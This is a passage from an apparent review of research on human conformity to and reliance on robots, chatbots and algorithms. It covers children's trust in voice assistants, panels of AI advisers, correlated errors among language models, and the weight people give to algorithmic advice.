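### Voice assistants and chatbots

Many children now ask Alexa or Siri questions. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, asked 143 children aged 4 to 6 whether they would rather take a science question to a voice assistant or to "a child like you". Most chose the assistant. The experimenter then read out an explanation from each. One always gave a real explanation, for example that fish take in water through their gills and draw oxygen from it into their blood. The other always gave a circular one, for example that fish breathe under water and don't live on land.

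On the first question, significantly more children preferred the assistant's explanation, and whether that explanation was circular made no detectable difference. Haber and colleagues cite earlier studies in which four-year-olds could already tell circular explanations from better ones. The same adult read both explanations aloud, so the children were not reacting to the assistant's voice or fluency and seem to have deferred to the name of the source.

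However, a child of the same age is a weak alternative to the assistant for questions about electricity or rain. In a further experiment with 167 children, Haber and colleagues replaced the peer with a classroom teacher, and children still preferred to ask the assistant and to trust its explanations. During the experiment, the children never saw the assistant prove more accurate than the teacher, so they presumably relied on its reputation or on their own experience with such devices at home.

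*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that children trusted a chatbot more if it was consistently correct, drew on known sources, kept to its area of expertise and admitted its mistakes. But some middle-school students deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what they were built to do. A child who calls a chatbot trustworthy may therefore not believe what it says. We also can't infer from these judgments whether a child would give up a correct answer because a chatbot disagreed.

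### Why children might yield to robots

Vollmer's explanation, quoted by Bower in *Science News*, is that children may see a robot "as a social character" rather than a machine. The robots' size might contribute to this. In Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018), Vollmer suggested that children could see such small robots as being on their own level, but said the cause was still unknown.

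*Minds of Machines* reports that children believe interactive technologies have feelings, minds and moral status, and that younger children believe this more than older ones. A child who thinks a robot can be disappointed in him has a reason to agree with it that an adult lacks. If this explains why children conform, those who attribute the most mind to the robots should yield the most. Vollmer and colleagues couldn't test this because they didn't give the children a questionnaire.

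The evidence from word learning is mixed on whether children trust a robot more if they think it has psychological agency. Brink and Wellman found that three-year-olds did, but Flanagan and colleagues found no such relationship among children aged 4 to 7. In their study, children trusted the robot more if they thought it knew the answers to a lot of questions. Adults who saw the robot as more human-like trusted it less.

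Another explanation is that young children are still learning to judge sources. The review *Shall I Trust You?* links selective trust to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and believe, and cites an early study in which four-year-olds favoured a previously accurate informant but three-year-olds did not. This could help explain the change between three and five. It does not explain well why children aged 7 to 9 followed robots that were wrong about lines, because six-year-olds in the word game already dropped an inaccurate partner quickly. However, the children in the word game learned the right answer after every round, while those judging lines got no feedback and could catch the robots' mistakes only by trusting their own eyes over the robots' answers.

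### A talking doll on right and wrong

Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts or perception, but Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018), in *My Doll Says It's OK*, tested moral judgments. Forty children aged 4 to 10 watched five short videos and said whether an act was "OK or not OK". Two questions were moral, about teasing and hitting another child, and three concerned conventions, such as taking out a toy during snack time. Fourteen children then answered again after hearing from an adult confederate, and 12 after hearing from My Friend Cayla, a doll that looks and sounds like a toddler and that the researchers operated by phone. The adult and the doll said that everything was OK and never argued. The remaining 14 children answered again without hearing from anybody.

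Compared with children who heard nobody, those who heard the adult changed significantly more answers about conventions (p = .012), and those who heard the doll changed significantly more answers about morality (p = .033). The adult's effect on moral answers (p = .208) and the doll's effect on answers about conventions (p = .142) were not significant.

The moral result is fragile because it rests on two questions put to a dozen children, and it would no longer be significant after a standard correction for these four comparisons. Williams and colleagues reported no direct test of the doll against the adult, so the data don't establish that children respond to dolls and people in opposite ways. Some children may have been testing Cayla's reactions. One child stared at the doll after its first "I think it's OK", rejected its answer, and then agreed with it on the next three questions. Nobody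 asked the children again once the doll had gone, so it is unclear whether any had come to think that teasing was fine.

The doll, Cayla, got almost no children to break a rule. A researcher asked 31 children not to look inside a box for five minutes and left each child with the doll, with an adult or alone. Once a minute, the doll or the adult urged the child to look. Eight children opened the box early, six of them with the adult. Several children scolded the doll instead. One told her she was being "very naughty" and moved the box out of her reach. Williams and colleagues think some children saw Cayla as a younger child who had not yet learned the rules.

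What a child thinks a robot is good at may matter more for social questions as children get older. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, described identical-looking robots to children aged 6 to 9. One could remember things and make choices, while another had feelings and knew "what's nice and what's mean". From about age seven and a half, children trusted the thinking robot over the feeling one on factual questions. They did not prefer the thinking robot when the question was how many cookies to give away.

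## Panels of chatbots: number, agreement and dissent

Unlike most of the robots in these experiments, chatbots usually explain their answers, and a person can put the same question to several of them within a minute. Researchers have therefore begun to study whether several AI advisers influence a person as a group, the way Asch's confederates did. They have varied the number of advisers, whether the advisers agree, and how human they seem.

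### How many advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports the fullest experiment on this question, with 348 adults from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person made 50 predictions from short profiles, all on one of three questions: whether an American in 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Participants answered before and after seeing the advice, as in other judge-advisor experiments.

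In the first of two studies, 260 participants had one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple tests and is much simpler than a chatbot. Each tree was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases. The language model GPT-4o turned each tree's main reasons into a short written explanation. Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64 per cent of the time.

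The number of advisers did not significantly change how much people relied on them. On the income task, participants whose first answer differed from the AI's, or from the panel majority's, switched in 54 per cent of cases with one AI, 64 per cent with three and 60 per cent with five. The figures were 33, 40 and 40 per cent for reoffending and 43, 45 and 40 per cent for dating. Participants with three AIs made slightly more accurate predictions than those with one on income (73.7 against 70.6 per cent) and dating (medians of 68 and 64 per cent), but not on reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

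*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported an earlier experiment in which three chatbots influenced people more than a single chatbot did. The 93 participants discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents, which took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. The agents' scripted arguments were the same in every condition. A lone agent gave all of them, while multiple agents took turns. Participants knew they were talking to AI and rated their opinions on a six-point scale before and after the discussions.

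When the agents disagreed with them, participants who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it (p < .05). Five agents did not change opinions significantly more than one did. Song and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that participants resisted because five agents pushed too hard. Participants with five agents did report more pressure to agree than those with one. In answer to an open question, one person in the single-agent group mentioned feeling pressure, as did four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group, one of whom compared the agents to a high-school clique.

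These results are hard to attribute to the number of agents alone. When there were several agents, they also praised one another's points, and participants recalled the host announcing that the others all agreed. The five-agent group was nearly seven years younger on average than the other two groups, and its younger members reported more pressure. Three agents had greater influence on the topic of video games but not on self-driving cars. With about 30 people in each group and many comparisons, some statistically significant results could be due to chance.

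Song and colleagues concluded that the agents exerted normative but not informational influence, because participants' ratings of informational influence did not rise with the number of agents. But one of the statements they used to measure informational influence was "My decision was influenced by the opinion of the agent(s)", and someone who had merely given in to pressure could also agree with that.

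### Whether they agree

Agreement within the panel mattered far more than its size. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Tsuchiya and Baba's participants switched after the AI or the panel's majority contradicted them. The AIs were each right 70 per cent of the time, and the second column shows how strongly each vote would favour the majority's answer if their mistakes were independent.

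| Panel's vote | Odds for the majority's answer | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 2.3 to 1 | 54 | 33 | 43 |
| 3–0 | 12.7 to 1 | 84 | 56 | 63 |
| 2–1 | 2.3 to 1 | 44 | 28 | 35 |
| 5–0 | 69 to 1 | 88 | 67 | 65 |
| 4–1 | 12.7 to 1 | 74 | 38 | 42 |
| 3–2 | 2.3 to 1 | 30 | 21 | 28 |

Participants switched about twice as often when a panel of three AIs was unanimous as when it was not. In panels of five, a single dissenter significantly reduced switching on reoffending and dating, but not on income. Asch also found that a single ally sharply reduced errors. The pattern may also explain why panel size made so little difference overall, since a larger panel has more influence when it is unanimous but is unanimous less often.

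Participants followed a 3–0 vote more than a 4–1 vote on all three tasks, although both have a margin of three and would be equally strong evidence if the advisers were independent. They also followed a lone AI more than a 3–2 majority, even though the margin is one in both cases. Tsuchiya and Baba did not test these differences, which are between separate groups of about 30 people. If the differences are real, people react to disagreement itself. This can be sensible, because a split vote may be a sign that the case is hard.

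People were more likely to accept both good and bad advice when the panel was unanimous. On the income task, when the AIs were right and the participant had been wrong, participants switched in 90 per cent of unanimous cases and 46 per cent of split ones. When the AIs' majority was wrong and the participant had been right, participants kept the right answer 21 per cent of the time against a unanimous panel and 60 per cent against a split one. The pattern was the same on the other two tasks, where participants kept a right answer against a unanimous panel 42 and 32 per cent of the time. The averages for wrong unanimous panels are imprecise because unanimous panels were seldom wrong, so each participant saw few such cases.

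Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign agreement at random, so the cases that produced unanimous panels may differ in other ways from those that produced split ones. On income and dating, participants were more confident in their first answers when the panel was later unanimous, which suggests that these cases were easier. Participants who got an easy case wrong may have made a slip and been glad to correct it. On reoffending, however, initial confidence was almost the same for both kinds of case (3.66 and 3.69 on a scale from 0 to 6), and participants still switched twice as often when the panel was unanimous.

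Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, avoided this problem. They had 240 people judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system that combined separate assessments of the car's photographs and its specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the system's overall advice was right 75 per cent of the time, whether the two assessments agreed or not. Some participants saw both assessments and others saw only the overall advice. Seeing the assessments agree made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing them conflict made no difference.

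Because participants judged the same cars with and without this information, the difficulty of the cases can't explain the result. But the two assessments were parts of one system, and people may react differently to separate advisers. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, a dissenting AI did seem to make people more cautious.

### A dissenter in the conversation

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested whether seeing an AI change its mind leads people to change theirs. Their 480 participants chatted with an AI that tried to persuade them to eat more regular or balanced meals. In three of the four conditions, a second AI called Yuu joined the conversation as a fellow listener. Yuu raised doubts at first. In two of these conditions it was persuaded in the third of five turns, and in the other it remained unpersuaded.

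The results show more clearly that an unpersuaded AI reduces attitude change than that a persuaded one increases it, which is the effect the title suggests. Participants who had first made small talk with Yuu changed their attitude by 0.63 points more, on a five-point scale, if Yuu accepted the argument than if it remained unpersuaded. But people who had no Yuu in the conversation also changed by 0.36 points more than those who saw it remain unpersuaded. Attitudes changed by about 0.27 points more with a persuaded Yuu than with no Yuu, but this difference was not significant. Without the small talk, attitudes changed slightly less with a persuaded Yuu than with no Yuu, again not significantly.

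Participants' acceptance of the argument rose sharply at the turn where Yuu gave in, which Sasaki and Inaba interpreted as a direct effect of Yuu giving in. However, participants rated their own acceptance only after the conversation, while rereading all of it, and Yuu's change of position may have affected how they judged their own replies. When Yuu held out, it also kept voicing doubts, and some participants may have been persuaded by those doubts rather than conforming.

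### How human they seem

For their second study, Tsuchiya and Baba recruited another 88 people and gave the three AIs names, photographs of human faces and a conversational tone. A separate check confirmed that people found these advisers more human-like. Participants switched about as often as those who had seen the plain version: 63 against 64 per cent on income, 41 against 40 on reoffending and 52 against 45 on dating. With about 30 people per group, the study could have missed a modest effect, but the human-like features evidently did not make the panel much more influential.

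Participants also reported little pressure in either study, with average ratings of how pushy the AIs were ranging from 0.96 to 1.59 on a scale from 0 to 6. In the first study, Tsuchiya and Baba looked for signs of normative and informational influence by correlating how often people switched answers with how much pressure they felt and how intelligent they thought the AI was. Three of the 18 correlations were significant, all in groups with several AIs, but about one would be expected by chance. Some participants' comments suggest social pressure ("I felt I had to go along"), while others said they changed their answer because they were thinking in terms of a majority vote.

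Familiarity may matter more than appearance. In Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, participants who had chatted with Yuu about exercise, sleep or cleaning before it accepted the argument changed their attitude by 0.43 points more than those who had not (p < .01). They may have come to like Yuu and given its opinion more weight. But they had also spent five extra turns talking about their habits, which could have made them more receptive to advice whatever Yuu did. The two explanations are hard to separate because no group chatted with Yuu's persuader beforehand instead.

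### Groups that mix people and machines

Qin and colleagues' experiment with a robot among human confederates showed that a machine can add to a human majority or weaken it. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens as machines become the majority. In groups of 24, people and AI agents described the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces over 40 rounds. In each round, the researchers paired members at random without telling them who their partner was. Both partners wrote a description, then saw the other's and a score for how similar the two were.

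Groups with three agents ended with slightly more similar descriptions than an all-human group. The final descriptions were 23 per cent less alike when agents made up a third of the group and 15 per cent less alike when they made up half. Agreement recovered when agents made up three quarters of the group. Groups with few agents tended to settle on a likeness, such as a sitting rabbit, while the group with 18 agents listed triangles and squares. When at least a third of the members were agents, people moved further towards the agents' initial wording than the agents moved towards the people's.

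Chen and colleagues then showed participants some of their past exchanges and asked whether they thought each partner was human or AI, and how willing they were to adopt the partner's description. People were less willing if they thought the partner was an AI, and more willing if the description was close to what the whole group was saying. In the group with the most agents, the reluctance to adopt a supposed AI's description disappeared, but people there agreed less with the final description than people in the group with few agents did.

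Chen and colleagues call this attraction to the group's wording conformity pressure, but it may simply be a good way to play the game. Players aimed to match their partners, there was no correct description, and a person surrounded by 18 agents would match most often by writing as they did. The group with 18 agents also included only six people, and each proportion appears to rest on a single group, so chance events early in a game could account for some of the differences.

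The agents' influence came partly from their similarity. Before anyone had interacted, the agents' descriptions were much more alike than the people's, because all the agents ran on the same language model. This gave the group something to converge on in a matching game, but it makes the agents' agreement less informative when people want to know what is true.

### What agreement among AIs is worth

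Suppose three advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If they make mistakes independently, all three are right on 34.3 per cent of questions (0.7³) and all three are wrong on 2.7 per cent (0.3³), so when they agree, they are right 93 per cent of the time (34.3/37). If they are copies that always give the same answer, they agree on every question but are right only 70 per cent of the time, no more often than one adviser alone.

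Whether the advisers on a panel are independent or copies of one another can decide whether a person should give way, though the two panels look the same on the screen. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time on such questions has odds of 4 to 1 in favour of her own answer. Three independent advisers who disagree with her give odds of 12.7 to 1 in favour of theirs, so she should switch. If the three are copies, the odds are only 2.3 to 1, and she should keep her answer.

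Actual language models fall between these extremes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) attributes each model's errors to a hidden factor common to all the models plus noise particular to that model. In a cruder version, suppose that the three advisers give one shared answer on half of all questions and answer independently on the other half. When all three agree, they are right 76 per cent of the time. A unanimous answer from five such advisers is right slightly less often, 74 per cent of the time, because five independent advisers rarely all agree, so a unanimous answer is more likely to be a shared one.

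Language models share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

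Random picking is a weak baseline, because people, like machines, choose some wrong options more often than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that on 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts reduces error as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts would. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 to about 2.1. Adding more equally correlated models would never raise the models' figure above 1.3.

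Consulting a wider range of models may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong option and could outvote it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that models also err in the same direction when they estimate quantities, and that models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike in this than others. (AI agents that see one another's answers may also conform to each other, but that is a different question.)

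Participants may have been right to follow Tsuchiya and Baba's unanimous panels. The decision trees were not independent, because they had all learned from the same 500 cases, but their unanimous answers were more accurate than the participants' own. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the agents only divided up a script that a single agent could deliver, so having more of them added no evidence. Opinions still shifted more with three agents than with one.

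Neither experiment varied what participants believed about how the AIs were related. If people treat agreement as evidence, a unanimous panel should influence them less once they learn that its members are copies of one model. In practice, people may be unable to find this out. Two of the models that Kim and colleagues compared, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

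## How much weight people give an algorithm's advice

Tsuchiya and Baba's participants could only keep their own prediction or switch. When the advice is a number, people can move part of the way toward it, and the weight of advice measures how far they move. In the usual experiment with machines, everyone sees the same number, but the experimenter tells some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. If the two groups give the number different weights, the label must be the reason.

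### The same advice under two labels

The best-known experiments of this kind are in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). In the first, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the figure 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study and one pound below his actual weight. Some participants read that it was the average estimate of past participants, and others that an algorithm had run calculations on past participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm. People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. Their confidence also rose more under the algorithm label, by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale compared with 4.5.

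Logg and colleagues then tested questions of taste, where one might expect people to prefer human advice, and later varied how they described the human source.

| What participants estimated | Human source | Weight, human label | Weight, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | Average of past participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chart positions of ten pop songs | 275 past participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
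| How someone would rate a possible date | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The same man's weight | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| A person's age | One of 314 past participants | 0.24 | 0.34 |

All five differences are statistically significant. Logg and colleagues showed the materials of the dating experiment to 119 researchers, who expected participants to give 0.14 more weight to advice labelled as human than to advice labelled as algorithmic. Participants actually gave about 0.12 more weight to the advice labelled as algorithmic.

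Participants could also infer something about the quality of the advice from its label. In the last two rows, the human adviser was a single stranger, whose guess deserves less weight than most calculations do. That can't explain the first three rows, where the human label described a whole group, but the word "algorithm" may have suggested a cleverer method than averaging the estimates. In the first experiment, participants who were better with numbers gave slightly more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, but not to advice labelled as human. All of this looks like informational influence, because people seem to have guessed which source was more competent, and nothing in the procedure gave them a reason to seek the algorithm's approval.

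### Against one's own judgment, and among experts

Logg and colleagues let 52 people choose whether to hear from an algorithm or another participant, and 39 chose the algorithm. In another experiment, 403 people prepared to rank American states by their number of airline passengers. Before seeing any information, they chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent chose the algorithm's, compared with 66 per cent when the alternative was their own. Logg and colleagues suggest that some earlier reports of algorithm aversion reflected people's high opinion of their own judgment.

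The instructions had described this algorithm as a sophisticated model built by thoughtful analysts, which probably led people to give its advice more weight. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about evenly when they simply chose between a human and an algorithm in various settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

Two thirds of people chose to stake money on an algorithm's estimates over their own, while people in other experiments moved no more than halfway towards an algorithm's estimate. Differences in task and timing may both contribute. People who chose the algorithm had not yet made an estimate, while people in the other experiments had already entered one. Deutsch and Gerard's students also yielded far less after writing down a first answer.

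In a study by Logg and colleagues, national security professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. The researchers put the same four questions to 70 of these professionals, all American, and 301 people from an online work platform. One question asked how much a man weighed, and the others asked for the probability of events such as Britain formally notifying the European Union that it would leave. The online participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to people's. Their forecasts were more accurate than the professionals' when the advice came from an algorithm, but the two groups did about equally well when it came from people.

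Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals were less accurate because they resisted the advice. The evidence is weak, because it comes from three forecasts and the interaction was only just significant (p = .042). On one of the three, the advice gave a 12 per cent chance to an event that then happened, so following it would have made the forecast worse for anyone who had started with a higher figure. The professionals were also older and nearly all men, so the groups differed in more than expertise.

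### Harder questions

If people follow an algorithm because they think it is more competent, they should follow it most when they are least confident in their own judgment. Bogert, Schecter and Watson tested this in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (2021) by asking about 1,500 people to estimate the size of crowds in photographs, which ranged from 15 to 5,000 people. Each easy picture was an enlarged quarter of a hard one. Participants were told that the advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the true number.

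In the first experiment, each participant received advice from either an algorithm or a crowd. Participants gave the algorithm's advice about 0.11 more weight than the crowd's on easy pictures, and this gap was 0.036 larger on hard ones. In the second experiment, every participant received both kinds of advice. The gap on easy pictures was not significant (0.027), but it was again larger on hard ones, by 0.038. In a third experiment, the gap was 0.037 larger on hard pictures than on easy ones.

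Difficulty consistently increased people's preference for the algorithm's advice over the crowd's, but the effect was small. In the first experiment, moving from easy to hard pictures raised the weight on the crowd's advice by about 0.13 and the weight on the algorithm's by about 0.17, so most of the increase was not specific to machines. Bogert and colleagues also note that earlier studies had found either no effect of difficulty on the preference for algorithms or the opposite effect. Counting people in a dense crowd is a tedious task that people expect computers to do well, so the result may not carry over to questions that call for subjective judgment.

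In the third experiment, the advice on half the pictures was twice the true number. People gave this bad advice about 0.11 less weight than good advice when it came from the crowd, and over 0.14 less when it came from the algorithm. But the paper's coefficients imply that on the hard pictures, people gave the doubled number about as much weight as the correct one. They had little other basis for an estimate and could not tell that the advice was wrong.

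### Newer studies

Experiments that still use the word "algorithm" continue to find algorithm appreciation. *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, by Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, reports two preregistered studies in which the advice was identical whatever its stated source. The researchers expected people to turn against the algorithm after seeing that it was good but not perfect, but people still discounted its advice less than a human's. People gave no more weight to advice that supposedly combined the two sources than to the algorithm's alone.

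The results are less uniform when studies use the word "AI" instead of "algorithm". In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, human advice influenced decisions more than AI advice when the advisers were equally reliable, but not when their accuracy varied. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) plots data from Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) and finds that people revised their beliefs similarly whether the advice was labelled "human" or "AI". It also objects to giving identical advice under both labels, because a human adviser chosen for agreeing with the machine is not typical, and participants may form strange beliefs about where that person's advice comes from.

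People can also like a machine's advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people favoured a language model's advice over a person's, but then made much the same decisions about donating money as people who had received no advice. Only 64 per cent of those with a human adviser believed they were chatting with a human, though the result held among those who did. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), readers rated the same AI-written advice higher when it was labelled as an expert's than when it had no label.

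The simplest reading is that people give more weight to advice labelled "algorithm" than to advice labelled "another participant" because they presume the algorithm is more accurate. On this reading, the difference shrinks or disappears when the human is an expert or when people know how reliable each adviser is. No study here tests this directly by attributing identical numerical advice to a named language model and to ordinary people. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes the wider evidence as mixed, with some studies finding aversion to algorithms, some appreciation and some neither.

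### What an average weight can hide

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from how they calculate the weight. When the advice is very close to a person's first answer, the weight can be extreme or undefined, so every team needs rules for these cases. Logg and colleagues raised negative weights to 0 and lowered those above 1 to 1. Bogert and colleagues excluded weights below −1 or above 2 and left the rest unchanged. If three people have weights of 0, 0.3 and 2.5, the average is 0.93 without adjustment, 0.43 under Logg's rule and 0.15 under Bogert's.

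*Reciprocity of social influence* describes how to avoid the problem by requiring participants to place their final answer between their first answer and the advice. This keeps the weight between 0 and 1, but it also prevents participants from moving away from the advice.

Dropping the cases where the advice matches the participant's first answer can also affect the results. In Bogert and colleagues' first two experiments the advice was always correct, so they dropped exactly the cases in which the participant had already counted correctly, which must have been mostly easy pictures. They also excluded 14 people from the first experiment because they had always ignored the advice or always adopted it exactly. An estimate of how many people defer completely to a machine would need to include them.

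In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, the weights people gave to advice labelled as an algorithm's had a standard deviation of 0.37. It would have been 0 if everyone had moved 45 per cent of the way to the advice, and 0.29 if the weights had been spread evenly between 0 and 1. The actual figure is larger than both, so a good many people must have barely moved or accepted the advice almost whole, rather than compromising.

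The label raised the average weight on advice by 0.15. This algorithm appreciation could mean that everybody leaned a little further towards the algorithm, or that an extra 15 people in 100 deferred to it completely, giving up their own estimate. Researchers can tell which happened by counting how many people ignore the advice and how many adopt it, and measuring how far the rest move.

### The rational weight

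The best weight to give an independent adviser is J/(J + A), where J and A are the judge's and the adviser's error variances. A judge who uses a weight w therefore acts as if the adviser's error variance were (1 − w)/w times her own. Logg and colleagues' participants gave advice a weight of 0.30 when it was labelled as the average of past guesses, as if its error variance were 2.3 times theirs, and 0.45 when it was labelled as an algorithm's, as if it were 1.2 times theirs. So even the people who "appreciated" the algorithm treated its advice, on average, as slightly worse than their own guess, although it was off by one pound.

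Judges and advisers often make the same mistakes, and this changes the sum. If their errors have covariance C, the final answer has an error variance of (1 − w)²J + w²A + 2w(1 − w)C, which is smallest when

w = (J − C)/(J + A − 2C).

When the judge and adviser are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is still 0.5. If the adviser has a quarter of the judge's error variance, the best weight is 0.8 when their errors are independent. It rises to 1 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because the judge's answer then adds nothing to the adviser's. At higher correlations, the best answer is farther from the judge's answer than the advice is, so a weight above 1 is not always a mistake.

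In their age experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that the advice came either from one of 314 past participants or from an algorithm that had based it on all 314. They set the ideal weight at 0.5 for the person's advice and 1 for the algorithm's. A weight of 1 is very nearly right if the algorithm took a simple average, because a judge who is no better than the 314 should then give the advice a weight of 314/315, even if everybody's errors are equally correlated. People actually gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they fell short of the ideal by 0.26 and 0.66.

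Participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight than another person's, but they also missed more of the improvement it could have brought. If errors are independent, giving one other person's estimate a weight of 0.24 leaves 64 per cent of the original error variance, when the best weight would leave 50 per cent. Giving the algorithm's advice, the average of 314 people's estimates, a weight of 0.34 leaves 44 per cent, when the best weight would leave almost none. However, participants had to work out for themselves what the algorithm had done with the 314 estimates, and some may reasonably have doubted that it was sensible.

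But not knowing how good the adviser is can't be the whole explanation. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial agents. One agent was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, another was 20 points less accurate, and a third was equally accurate. The other four differed in confidence, or in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. The researchers built a statistical model to calculate the best possible final answer on every trial from the information the participant had.

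Participants adjusted to the different agents, and the advice generally helped them. But they still gave too much weight to their own judgment and confidence, and fell furthest short of the ideal with the better advisers. In the second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants their own accuracy and the agent's, and the errors persisted.

This tendency, called egocentric discounting, long predates AI, and Kostopoulou (2026) calls it one of the most consistent findings in the field in *Advice taking in medical decision making*. People typically give a human peer's advice a weight of 0.30 to 0.35 when 0.5 would be best, according to Logg and colleagues. *Dynamic modulation of social influence by indirect reciprocity* reports a mean weight of 0.28 among 36 people who knew their partner was a computer, and only one of them averaged more than 0.5. But a low weight protects people when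 the advice is bad, as it was for half the pictures in Bogert and colleagues' third experiment.

People with two advisers may be an exception. If a person thinks each adviser is as accurate as she is, and all three err independently, she should give each of the three estimates a third of the weight. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people make forecasts about municipal tasks. Participants who had advice from both a company's AI system and a personal AI assistant gave roughly a third of the weight to their own first forecast.

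### When everyone gets the same advice

Even when each person gives advice only modest weight, it can make a group's answers much more alike. Suppose many people answer the same numerical question, and their answers have variance V. They then all see the same advice, a, and give it the same weight, w, so a person who first said x now says (1 − w)x + wa. The term wa is the same for everyone, so it shifts all the answers equally, and the variance becomes (1 − w)²V. With w = 0.3, each person stays closer to their first answer than to the advice, but the variance falls by about half, to 0.49V, whether the advice is right or wrong.

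The assumption that everyone sees the same advice is more plausible for a machine than for human advisers. Liu and Sinchaisri point out that anyone can often reproduce the output of a widely available AI system by asking it the same question. If everyone instead asked a different person, and these advisers' answers varied as much as their own, the variance would fall to 0.58V (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). Much of the convergence therefore comes from averaging two opinions and would happen without a common source.

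When people all take advice from the same source, their average answer can become less accurate even as each person's answer improves. Suppose 100 people make independent estimates centred on the truth, each with an error variance of 1. The average of their estimates has an error variance of 0.01, because most of the individual errors cancel out. If they all give a weight of 0.3 to the same, equally accurate adviser, each person's error variance falls to 0.58, but that of the average rises to about 0.095, because everyone shares part of the adviser's error. The average would improve only if the adviser's error variance were below about 0.057. Bogert and colleagues cite experiments in which social influence reduced the wisdom of crowds.

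The assumption that everyone uses the same weight is plainly false. If weights vary with a standard deviation s around a mean of w, and are unrelated to people's first answers, the variance becomes

[(1 − w)² + s²]V + s²d²,

where d is the distance between the advice and the average first answer. With the spread that Logg and colleagues found under the human label in their first experiment (a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.35), advice that matches the group's average leaves 61 per cent of the variance instead of 49.

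The extreme case is a population in which 30 per cent of people adopt the advice outright and the rest ignore it. The mean weight is still 0.3, but the variance falls only from V to 0.7V when the advice matches the group's average. If the advice is more than about 1.2 standard deviations from that average, the variance rises, because the people who adopted it form a cluster away from the rest.

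## When people reject an algorithm's advice

Logg and colleagues found that people gave a number more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm. Four years earlier, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had reported what looks like the opposite. Their paper *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) described people who preferred a human forecaster to an algorithm that did better. This aversion can lead to worse predictions. They cite a review of 136 studies in which algorithms predicted human health and behaviour 10 per cent better than people did, on average.

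Researchers have proposed three main causes of algorithm aversion: people see the algorithm make mistakes, they can't change its answer, or they think the task needs a human.

### Seeing the algorithm make mistakes

In the first of Dietvorst and colleagues' five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read a few facts about real past students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's success as a percentile relative to classmates. The researchers told them that analysts had built a statistical model to make the same predictions from the same facts.

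One group then made predictions for 15 students and learned how accurate those predictions were. Another saw the model's predictions for 15 students alongside the true results. A third group did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the true result.

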